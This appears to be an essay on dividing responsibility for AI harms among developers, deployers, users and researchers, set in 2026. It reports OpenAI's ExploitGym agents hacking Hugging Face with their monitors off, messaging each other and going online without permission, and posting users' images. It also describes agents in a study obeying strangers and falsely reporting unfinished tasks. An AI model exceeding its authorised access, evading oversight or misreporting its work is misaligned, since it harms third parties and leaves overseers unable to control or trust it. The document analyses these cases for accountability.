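In *Closing the Responsibility Gap*, Gong (2025) combines control and benefit in a rule for cases where nobody seems to be responsible. The rule assigns responsibility primarily to people who intentionally and voluntarily used their earlier control in a way that left the situation uncontrolled, and who expected to benefit personally. Gong claims that, in theory, every responsibility gap involves at least one such person, so the rule can close them all.

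Whether this is true depends on what counts as a personal benefit. An unpaid aid worker who installs the cancer program in a remote district gives up control over each diagnosis but expects no gain. If the designers also worked for nothing, nobody meets the condition and the responsibility gap remains. Gong could count the satisfaction of helping people as a benefit, but then the condition would exclude almost no one who acts voluntarily.

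The rule can also pick out the wrong person. A passenger in a self-driving taxi has voluntarily given up control and expects to benefit by getting home. If the taxi hits a cyclist, the passenger seems to meet both conditions just as the taxi company does. The obvious difference is that the company could have known how often its cars fail to detect cyclists. Adding a knowledge condition would clear the passenger, but it would also clear a company that could not have known the risk, and Gong's rule was meant for such cases.

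Gong's proposal is a better basis for requiring compensation than for assigning blame. A company that knowingly gave up control to make money, and so exposed other people to a risk, has little reason to object if it has to compensate them. But if the company was careful, expecting a profit does not make it blameworthy.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was the developer, deployer and user of the models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. It had built them, was running them on its own systems and had set their task. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company was using ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release was mainly responsible for the break-in. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some may have no solution.

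OpenAI had deliberately made the models less likely to refuse to hack. It had also left out the filters, standing instructions and automatic reviews that it uses in its public products, and was not running the monitors that check models' written reasoning for signs of trouble.

Some of these omissions are easier to defend than others. A company cannot measure how well a model hacks if the model refuses to try, but it can read the model's reasoning during the test without lowering its score. OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Those monitors may benefit from hindsight, because the company improved its monitoring while investigating the incident. But it already had monitors in July and was using them on other work.

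OpenAI also had warnings. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. According to OpenAI's technical report, a security tool raised an alert on 27 June and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 4 July, the agents' activity caused an outage, and responders found that agents had compromised part of the research environment. They repaired it, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The main intrusion into Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July.

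The leaders who dealt with the outage did not realise that the agents had been exchanging messages or what this meant. That may excuse them individually, depending on whether they should have asked, but it does not excuse the company, which had the information. OpenAI has since told its staff to pause an activity after a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Had that rule been in force on 27 June, the burden of proof might have fallen on those who wanted to continue.

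Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. After another alert on 19 July, OpenAI staff investigated the agents, and on 20 July they linked the agents to the break-in and told Hugging Face. OpenAI announced its part on 21 July. It also notified other services and account owners that the agents had affected. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that by late September OpenAI had notified dozens of third parties as a result of a wider review of its models' behaviour. The review also found 53 cases in which agents had posted users' images to hosting sites.

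OpenAI has accepted a good deal of responsibility. It wrote that the incident "should never have occurred" and that weaknesses in its response to early warnings had contributed. But its two accounts of 26 August differ on the early signals. The technical report says only that some of them "could have triggered an earlier response", whereas the summary says that they "should have", which admits that somebody ought to have acted differently.

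The public record is least detailed on the points that matter most for assigning blame. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it gave the agents. The company also asked its outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so their review did not cover the sighting in May or the decision not to stop the test in June.

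Other parties besides OpenAI were involved. JFrog supplied software for the research environment, outside researchers had written the test, and some Hugging Face users had left their login details where anyone could find them.

| Party | Control | Knowledge of the risk | Role | Power to prevent or repair | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Chose the test, safeguards and monitoring | Had warnings from late May | Developer, deployer and user | Could have stopped the test | Learned what its models could do |
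| JFrog | Designed its own software | Heard of a flaw on 6 July | Supplier | Could fix flaws it knew about | Gained a user of its software |
| ExploitGym's creators | Wrote the tasks | Suspected that some were impossible | Researchers | Could warn testers | Others used their test |
| Account holders | Managed their own login details | Should have known that strangers might use them | Customers of Hugging Face | Could change the details | None |
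| Hugging Face | Ran its own systems | Had none until it detected the intrusion | Guardian of its users' data | Contained the intrusion | None |

On these facts, nearly all the blame belongs to OpenAI, which decided to run hacking tests without monitoring. JFrog had to fix its software, but it did not make that decision. The account holders were careless, but that does not excuse OpenAI.

Some commentators thought that describing the models as having acted alone obscured the company's responsibility. In NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, the social scientist Hannes Cools says that such language deflects some criticism from the company, because people decided to switch off the safeguards. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher, stresses how little human direction the models had. Both can be right, since people at OpenAI chose to run the test without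 monitors but nobody there chose Hugging Face as a target.

Hugging Face mostly asked OpenAI for an explanation and help. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that he asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to help build cyber defences, and for the details of the hack so that others could study them. These are demands for answerability and forward-looking responsibility, and OpenAI could meet them before anyone settles who was at fault.

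A public interest law group sued OpenAI in September, arguing that it "is responsible for the conduct of its agents". A recent California law prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI acted on its own (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI says the suit has no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* points out that the main American law against hacking requires intent, which nobody at OpenAI seems to have had, and suggests that negligence may fit better.

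California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November. He wants the company to change its practices and to pay penalties for any money it made from the high-risk parts of its business. The demand for penalties bases responsibility on benefit. OpenAI replied that the state has singled it out for problems that other major AI companies share (Farrell, 2026, *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent*). If so, the others may deserve lawsuits too, but that doesn't make OpenAI any less at fault.

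### An agent that obeys a stranger

Responsibility is harder to divide when different people build an agent, own it and give it instructions. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with AI agents that had their own email accounts, often trying to make them fail. The paper defines an agent's owner as the person who sets it up and can change its permissions, and the provider as the organisation that supplies the underlying model. Some agents followed harmful instructions from people who were not their owners, and the paper treats responsibility for the resulting harm as an unresolved question.

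Suppose Maya has an AI agent manage the files of her small accounting firm. A stranger emails it, pretending to be in a hurry, and it deletes a client's tax records. If the stranger wanted this to happen, he deserves the most blame, because he knew what he was doing and chose to do it. Maya is also responsible, because she let the agent delete records without asking her and take instructions from anyone who wrote to it. The provider is responsible too, because it trained a model that treats a stranger's email as an order, and correcting this would protect every owner at once.

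How much Maya is to blame depends on what she should have known. The researchers in the study knowingly gave their agents very wide powers to see what would go wrong. If Maya did the same after reading about the results, she was reckless. If she bought an agent that the seller advertised as ready to run an office, she could reasonably assume that it would not obey strangers, and the seller is more to blame than she is. Some agents in the study also reported finishing tasks that they had not finished, so an owner cannot always learn what an agent has done by asking it.

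Maya must answer to her client either way, because she agreed to look after those records. That is true even if the stranger was an honest customer who asked the agent to tidy his own files and did not expect it to delete anyone else's. She can then demand an explanation, and perhaps money, from the seller.

The deployer of an AI system is in a position that resembles a dog owner's. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a proposal by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain at Harvard that draws on medieval English animal law. It would classify AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether someone can be held accountable for them. For example, in 2024 New York City launched a chatbot that told business owners they could take a cut of their workers' tips. Nobody had programmed it to say so, but the city, as its "owner", had to correct the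 mistake.

The comparison is useful for thinking about owners but leaves out providers. Unlike dog breeders, providers can keep changing a system after they sell it if it runs on their own servers.

### Models that nobody can recall

A developer that lets people download a model's weights gives up this power. Anyone can run a copy privately, train it further and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot monitor the copies or switch them off. Farrar reports that Weinstock and his colleagues compare low-risk models of this kind to foxes, which people tolerated although nobody owned them. Responsibility is diffuse because no single organisation maintains or deploys every version. Weinstock and his colleagues think a creator could still be liable for intentionally sharing a malicious model or for extreme carelessness.

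Ordinary carelessness in releasing a model's weights should be enough for blame, because the developer cannot control them afterward. Suppose a model has a flaw that injures ten people a day, and the developer discovers it after 30 days. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can withdraw it after 300 injuries. If people have downloaded it and half of the use continues after a warning, it injures five people a day for the remaining 335 days of the year, bringing the total to 1,975, more than six times as many. The developer should therefore test more before releasing weights than before offering the same model as a service. It cannot later excuse itself by saying that it had lost control, just as a drunk driver cannot.

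Releasing weights can also do a great deal of good. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack with leading commercial models, the models' safety filters blocked the work, so it used a downloadable model on its own computers. A developer may reasonably count such uses in favour of a release. The developer may be blameless if the benefits are large enough and it has tested the model properly, even though some copies will do harm.

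Someone who retrains a model to remove its safeguards is mainly to blame for what they then do with it. But if the developer knew that the safeguards could be removed in an afternoon, it should have assumed the model had none when deciding whether to release it. After the release, the developer can publish warnings and a corrected version, and ask the websites that host the model to take down the old one. Those websites also share forward-looking responsibility, because they can stop new downloads even though they cannot delete copies people already have.

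### Whether users should have checked

Companies that offer AI systems to the public often say that users should check the results. In June 2026, a German court rejected this defence and held Google liable for the AI summaries in its search results. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that Google also argued that people generally know not to trust AI blindly. The court held that the summaries were "above all an expression of Google's business activities".

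The ruling seems right about responsibility, whether or not it survives an appeal. Summaries are useful because they save people from reading the sources, so a company that offers them cannot reasonably expect everyone to read the sources anyway. The defence is even weaker when the victim is not the user. Schneier mentions the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac, whom a Google summary falsely identified as a sex offender. MacIsaac could not make strangers check what they read about him.

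Schneier estimates that Google produces 16,000 wrong search summaries every second, based on an error rate of about 10% and more than five trillion searches a year. This assumes that every search produces a summary, so the real figure must be lower. But Google can measure how often its summaries are wrong and correct common errors for everyone, while each reader can only check one answer at a time.

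Some users do have a duty to check. A pharmacist who passed on a summary's advice about two drugs without checking it would be at fault, because patients rely on pharmacists to check. Google would still have to answer for the error. But telling ordinary users to check everything may simply put them in the moral crumple zone.

### How contracts move responsibility

Small print can shift responsibility away from the people who control a system. In the pharmacy app example, the developer's contract might make the pharmacy responsible for testing the model, while the app's terms tell customers to consult a doctor before following its advice. The customer in hospital then has nobody to seek redress from, although she is the only one of the three who could not have tested the model or changed the app.

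Companies may agree by contract how much each will pay if the system causes harm. A pharmacy might accept the risk in return for a lower price, which is fair if it understands the risk and can do something about it. But a contract cannot change who controlled the training or who had seen the test results, and two companies cannot sign away the claims of a customer who did not agree to the contract.

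Contracts can also leave the cost of harm with people who are badly placed to prevent it. Suppose 50 pharmacies use the model, and a flaw costs each of them 10,000 euros a year in compensation. The developer could fix it for 50,000 euros, or each pharmacy could pay 8,000 euros for extra checks. If the contracts make the pharmacies pay for all the harm, each will buy the checks, and together they will spend 400,000 euros, eight times the cost of the fix. The developer has no financial reason to fix the flaw unless the pharmacies bargain together or threaten to leave.

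Long supply chains add to the problem because a company may not know who made each part of its product. Custers and colleagues give the example of an aircraft maker, which buys engines and other components from many suppliers but is responsible to airlines and passengers for the whole plane. The EU's new product rules take the same approach to companies that sell AI agents under their own brand.

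Custers and colleagues suggest that the law could assume everyone involved is liable unless they prove they owed no duty of care. This would stop companies from escaping liability by blaming one another, but Custers and colleagues acknowledge that it might also discourage innovation. A volunteer who had contributed a few lines to a free software library might have to hire a lawyer to prove that she had nothing to do with an accident. It would be fairer to apply the assumption only to businesses that sell or deploy the system.

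They also propose partial duties, such as a duty to report a problem without a duty to solve it. A pharmacist who notices a dangerous answer cannot retrain the model but can report the answer to the developer. This works only if someone there has a duty to read the report and act on it.

### When misuse relieves the developer

Custers and colleagues point out that makers have some responsibility to prevent unsafe use of their products. A user's misuse therefore does not automatically clear the developer. If a man who wants to poison his business partner asks the pharmacy app which drug would be hardest to detect, and the app answers at once, both he and the developer are to blame, since anyone could have expected such a question.

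If a user spends weeks finding a way around safeguards that experts had tested thoroughly, and then uses the system to poison someone, the developer is probably not to blame. On Kiener's account of strict answerability, the developer would still be answerable for what it had done to prevent such a poisoning. It would also have to close the loophole once it learned of it.

A company can expect some kinds of misuse even when its terms forbid them. Suppose the app's terms forbid questions about children's medicines, but the company's records show that a fifth of all questions are about children, which makes them part of the app's ordinary use. The company must either make the answers safe for children or stop the app from giving them, and it has no excuse if it just leaves the rule in the terms and keeps the revenue. A user who ignores a clear on-screen warning not to combine two particular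 drugs is in a different position, because the app gave him the information when he needed it.

A developer is at fault for leaving out a precaution only if its benefits would have justified the burden on everyone else. If the app receives a million questions a month, 20 of them from would-be poisoners, a filter might block 18 of the 20 but also 1% of the honest questions. About 10,000 honest people a month would then get no answer. That may be justified to prevent a murder, especially if they can ask a pharmacist instead, but not to stop people from finding out how much coffee will keep them awake.

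### A rule and its hard cases

A defensible rule is that each party is responsible for the choices it controlled, judged by what it knew or should have known, whatever anyone else did. Normally, a developer is responsible for how it trains and tests a model, and for whether and how it releases it. A deployer is responsible for what it uses the model for, what powers it gives the model and who checks the results. A user is responsible for the task they set and what they do with the output. An organisation that fills several of these roles, as OpenAI did in July 2026, has all of their responsibilities.

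This part of the rule settles blame. People who have accepted a role must also answer to those who rely on them in it, even if they were not at fault. Whoever can prevent the next accident should do so, or tell somebody who can. If no one is at fault but somebody has to pay, the businesses that expected to profit should pay, much as the EU's Product Liability Directive requires for injuries from defective products. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reports a similar view from law professor Anat Lior. She thinks leading AI developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, and that companies that host or deploy their models should share it if those companies' choices contribute to the harm.

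The rule does not help much if nobody can find the person most to blame. Somebody might download a model, remove its safeguards and use it anonymously to empty a pensioner's bank account. If the developer had good reasons for releasing the model and gave it away, the only person who profited is the thief, who cannot be made to pay because the police cannot identify them. The pensioner will have to bear the loss unless insurance or a public fund covers it.

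Harm can also result from interactions between different people's agents. Weinstock warns that an agent may divide a task among thousands of other agents, so that no human can reconstruct what happened. If every owner set sensible limits and no developer could have predicted the agents' combined effect, the companies that profited can be asked to pay, but perhaps nobody deserves blame.

It is also unclear how much an ordinary owner should have to learn. Drivers must pass a test, but Maya can give an agent access to all her clients' records without knowing anything about how it might fail. If she has to study its weaknesses first, few small firms will be able to use one safely. Otherwise, the seller has to make an agent that is safe for someone who knows nothing about it, and developers do not yet know how to guarantee that.

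## What individual researchers are responsible for

Holding a developer responsible for how it trained a model does not settle what each of its employees is responsible for, and a large AI company has thousands of them. Suppose Farah, an engineer at such a company, finds a way to train models 3% faster. The company uses her method to train a model that later helps criminals shut down a hospital's computers. Farah did not design the model's safeguards or decide to release it.

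### One person's part

Farah is responsible for her own work in the ordinary way. If she switched off a safety check to get the 3% and told nobody, she controlled that choice and knew about it, and the size of the company doesn't reduce her responsibility for it.

It is harder to say whether she shares responsibility for what happened to the hospital. The company would have built the model without her, only a little later. But unlike a payroll clerk, she knew what the company was building and meant to help build it.

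A researcher can also be responsible for keeping quiet. Suppose a colleague shows her test results in which the safeguards fail, and she realises that the managers deciding on the release have not seen them. Even though her training method has nothing to do with the failure, she is to blame for staying silent if she understands the danger, knows somebody who can act on it, and could tell them without an unreasonable sacrifice. A payroll clerk who saw and understood the results would have the same duty.

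### "If I don't, someone else will"

Researchers with doubts about their work often tell themselves that refusing to do it would change nothing. Jonathan Glover examined this argument in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. One of his examples is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits it would be better if nobody did this research, but points out that it will go on whether or not he takes the job.

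Bernard Williams had described a similar case two years earlier. George, a chemist with small children and poor health, cannot find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to another chemist who does not share his objections and will probably pursue the research more zealously.

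The argument for accepting runs like this:

1. What makes an act wrong is that it leaves things worse than they would otherwise have been.
2. If George refuses, someone else will do the work at least as well.
3. So accepting does not make things worse, and if George works more slowly than his rival, it makes them better.
4. So George may accept the job, and perhaps he ought to.

Thompson replied to officials who use this excuse that it would excuse every possible replacement too. His reply works well against someone who wants to escape blame afterwards. It works less well against someone who is still deciding what to do, as George is, because his refusal may change nothing.

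Williams attacked the first premise. He thought that people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves, and that utilitarians, who judge acts by their effects on everyone's welfare, don't allow for this. Utilitarians would require George to set aside the commitments he has built his life around whenever other people's plans make that the better option. Critics reply that George would be putting his conscience ahead of the lives of the people the weapons kill. Glover had more sympathy for judging acts by their consequences, but he pointed out that these include side effects, such as the influence of a refusal on other people.

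The second premise is seldom exactly true. Suppose Farah would otherwise stay for three years, her successor is 95% as good, and the company takes three months to find him. If she leaves, it loses all her work for three months and 5% of it for the other 33:

3 + 0.05 × 33 = 4.65 months,

or about 13% of the 36 months. Most of the loss comes from the empty desk rather than the difference in skill. If her successor comes from a rival, the rival has a vacancy too, so the industry as a whole loses more.

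Even 13% of one person's contribution could matter a great deal. Suppose 5,000 researchers together raise the chance of a disaster that would kill a million people by one percentage point. That adds 10,000 expected deaths, or two per researcher if they all contribute equally. After allowing for her replacement, Farah's decision to stay accounts for 13% of her share, or 0.26 of an expected death. She can't dismiss that harm, though she may think the good her models do outweighs it.

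The same discount applies to people who stay to do good. A company can replace a safety researcher too, so she can claim credit only for the safety work her successor would not have done. George's case is unusual because his rival would be worse in the way that matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the next model has a serious flaw. Farah would report it 50% of the time and her successor 20% of the time, and managers act on 40% of such reports. Her staying then stops a flawed release with a probability of 0.1 × (0.5 − 0.2) × 0.4, or 1.2%. If managers act on only 5% of reports, the figure falls to 0.15%. The case for staying therefore depends heavily on how often managers would act on her reports, which she may be able to find out.

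### Taking part in a wrong

Christopher Kutz's book *Complicity* (2000) argues that people are accountable for what a group does if they intentionally take part in it, even if their own actions make little difference to the outcome. He discusses the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945, in which so many planes took part that no single airman had much effect on how the city burned. On this view, a navigator who guided his plane to Dresden is accountable for the bombing because he meant to do his share of it.

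On this view, Farah is accountable for helping to build and release the model, because she meant to do her part. She did not mean to help anybody attack a hospital. If the company took every reasonable precaution, she took part in nothing wrong. If it took an unreasonable risk, she shares responsibility for that risk, provided she knew or should have known about it.

Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), keep a causal requirement. They hold that people are complicit only if they contribute to somebody else's wrong, or at least might have made a difference to it. How much blame complicit people deserve depends on how bad the wrong was, how much they contributed, what they knew, how free they were to refuse, and whether they shared the wrongdoers' purpose. A reluctant engineer is therefore less to blame than an enthusiastic one.

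Lepora and Goodin also think that complicity can be the right choice. In 1994, aid workers in camps for Rwandan refugees found that people who had organised the genocide controlled the camps and were taking some of the supplies. Innocent refugees might die if the workers left, but staying meant feeding killers. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières withdrew, while other sections stayed longer. Those who stayed may have been complicit but still justified in staying.

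This leaves some room for the argument from replacement. If George takes the job and slows the research down, that may justify his taking part. But he has still taken part, so he owes people an explanation, and he would lose his justification if he began to work as hard as his rival would have.

### Six weeks and two or three days

Companies make the same argument about their rivals. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building AI deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Anthropic has since tested how much one company can change by slowing down.

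On 30 November 2026, he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of text. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay. The company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment with human values and intentions. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from improving its models' capabilities to alignment and related work.

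The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated how much the six-week pause in pretraining will delay dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives a median of two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the pause, so the company loses much less than six weeks of progress. Amodei, in a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), calls six weeks "very substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, since Anthropic may lose a good part of its lead even if dangerous capabilities arrive only a few days later.

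The estimate does not show that Anthropic was free to start in November. It is about when dangerous capabilities will arrive, but the delay was mainly meant to make one model safer and harder to steal. If the company's security was too weak for that model, starting on time would have been wrong even if a rival was about to train a similar one with equally weak security.

It does show that postponing one training run is a poor way to slow the whole field. If Anthropic has a duty to slow the field, it has hardly begun to fulfill it. The method of delay also matters more than the number of days. Anthropic will try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones. Lifland estimates that if this continued throughout the period of rapid progress, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office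 work by about four weeks. Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

Some critics think AI companies should aim to stop, not just slow down. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He says Amodei is offering to slow to 85 when the driver needs to stop. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement, but would resume slowly if China seemed determined to race regardless. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) after earlier slowdowns that companies need "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". Amodei himself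 thinks a full stop is neither feasible nor desirable. Even on his view, a company that can gain only a few days by acting alone has a strong reason to seek rules that also bind its rivals.

If a thousand researchers had jointly insisted on the delay, an equal share of two and a half days would be less than four minutes each. That figure looks absurd, and it is little help in judging what any of them should have done, because no researcher could have gained four minutes alone. They could have refused together, and Kutz's account covers that kind of act.

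### Leaving or staying

Jacob Coxon, a pretraining researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years there and at OpenAI. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He argued that their safety work, though he did not call it fake, could not withstand the pressure to compete, and that private companies should not decide alone whether to build advanced AI systems. *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) quotes him as saying that "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners".

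Anthropic can presumably find someone else to do Coxon's pretraining work, but Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that 100 million people saw his posts. His replacement could not have had that effect, which is the kind of side effect Glover had in mind. The effect probably shrinks with each resignation, and an engineer who leaves quietly may have none.

A month later Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, made the general case for leaving in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). He argues that the companies' safety efforts are not slowing a dangerous race enough, and sometimes conflict with the aim of making the next model easier to ship. He says he is not judging those who stay, and grants that there are "real reasons to continue", because insiders have far more information and resources than the public. He has a stake in the matter, since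 he founded LawZero, a non-profit AI developer, and is asking insiders to join efforts like it.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, makes the case for working inside a company that builds AI. He writes that the risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it". He believes that a careful company can start a "Race to the Top", in which others copy its safety methods and compete for staff who care about them. When people accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this a few times. Another argument for staying is that less careful rivals would welcome a careful company's withdrawal and find it easier to hire afterward.

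Amodei admits that leading the race also speeds it up. His main claim is that Anthropic's existence lowers the overall risk, which nobody can check by observing an industry without Anthropic. The people who judge this claim from inside the company also have a lot to lose. Anthropic had raised 81 billion dollars on the stock market eleven days before his essay, and employees who own shares lose money if the company holds back. Bengio says he once fell into "motivated reasoning" under similar pressure, believing what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved.

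Neither side's advice suits every job. An engineer like Farah, who makes training faster, contributes directly to the race and can be replaced within months. Someone with the authority to stop a release, and a record of having used it, has a much better reason to stay. Anybody who stays to make the work safer should be able to say in advance what would make them leave. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. An employee can set a similar condition, which is more credible if she can afford to quit.

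In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Joe Benton (2026) describes colleagues who feel they must choose between being replaced by less conscientious people and "participating in enormous harm themselves". He chose to join METR and assess the companies from outside. There he can use his expertise without adding to what the companies can build, although METR depends on them for much of its information.

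Employees can also act together without leaving. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, compared the coming acceleration to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A company can replace one engineer in three months, but it could hardly replace a thousand. The signatories did not use this power by refusing to work, but their statement shows that they can organise, which makes it harder for any of them to say that they could only act alone.

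### What employees who have doubts know

In November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had already said publicly that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Stanciuc quotes him as adding that Anthropic is "trying its best" but does "not yet have a plan" for aligning superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human.

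Employees who hold such views can't plead ignorance of the risk. If they think releasing a model would be wrong and help release it anyway, they are to blame even on the strict view that all blame starts with an act the person believed to be wrong. But many probably don't think they are acting wrongly. They may believe that staying reduces the danger, or that a worse company would otherwise build advanced AI first. They then need a good justification, and FitzPatrick would still blame them for a mistaken one if they had been too dismissive to examine it. On Guerrero's view, they can be to blame even if they merely suspected that the release was wrong.

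Doubt is still different from knowledge. According to Axios, some of these insiders thought the problems were fixable, and it may be reasonable for an engineer to trust colleagues who have better evidence. A vague fear about the next decade also gives someone who writes code for data centres no particular precaution to take, but if there is doubt about whether a finished model is safe to release, the company can delay the release.

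Managers also cannot claim ignorance once employees have reported their doubts. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that David Robinson led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches. He resigned by early October and blamed the company's culture. He objected that OpenAI finds problems by trial and error, which "guarantees periodic failures", and said that these failures are growing (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures. If Robinson is right, managers who rely on this method are in the same position as the maker of the chatbot that fails ten times a day.

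### Publishing methods with distant uses

Companies build on the research academics publish, though academics seldom decide what a company releases. In 2014, Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio described a technique called attention, which let a translation program give more weight to the most relevant words in a sentence. Today's language models rely on a later form of it. Bengio now wonders whether the world would be better off if he and his colleagues had listened earlier to the people who warned them.

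It would be harsh to blame anyone for a paper on translation because of what an AI agent did twelve years later. The method had many good uses, the harmful ones depended on many later decisions by other people, and nobody could have named a precaution that would have prevented them. The argument that someone else would have done the work is also stronger in science than in most jobs, because other researchers often find the same result within months. Bengio is harder on himself about the warnings he played down. Playing them down may have been a fault, but taking them seriously would more plausibly have led him to start safety research sooner than to withhold the paper.

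A paper that explains how to strip the safeguards from a particular model has a direct and obvious harmful use, and the precaution is obvious too. The researcher can tell the developer before publishing and give it time to respond, as security researchers commonly do when they find a flaw in software. If people have already downloaded the model's weights, the developer cannot repair their copies, so the researcher has a stronger reason to leave out the details. Researchers whose older work turns out to be dangerous can't take it back, but because they understand it well, they have a forward-looking responsibility to warn people and help with defences.

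### What protecting whistleblowers changes

Farah's duty to report the failed safeguards depends partly on what she would lose by doing so. If she would lose her job, her visa and her shares, keeping quiet may be excusable unless the danger is grave. Legal protection makes reporting safer for employees, so it weakens this excuse and gives them more responsibility to report.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects whistleblowers at developers of frontier models only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not punish these employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or people within the company who can investigate. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel for reports. Farah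 makes training faster, so she would have to look for protection elsewhere, even though she saw the same test results as a colleague who is covered.

The law also does not protect an employee who goes to a newspaper. Companies have legitimate secrets, and an employee who publishes a model's weights to prove a point could do more harm than the model's makers. However, an employee cannot always tell in advance which disclosures a company will punish. Bot Mutiny mentions reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Colleagues who hear about this may decide to say less, whether or not the dismissals were justified.

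A protected warning does little good if the person who receives it cannot judge it or act on it. Benton wants companies to meet stricter standards for reporting incidents and near misses and to accept independent assessments, partly because a company could currently lose control of its systems without the public finding out. A regulator with that information could check Farah's report against other evidence, so she would not have to prove the danger alone.

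Once a researcher has reported a risk to a manager who can delay the release, most of the responsibility for what happens next passes to that manager. She may have to go further if she learns that he has suppressed her report, but she doesn't have to monitor him. If the company punishes her for speaking up and her colleagues then don't report the next risk, the company is to blame for not knowing about it.
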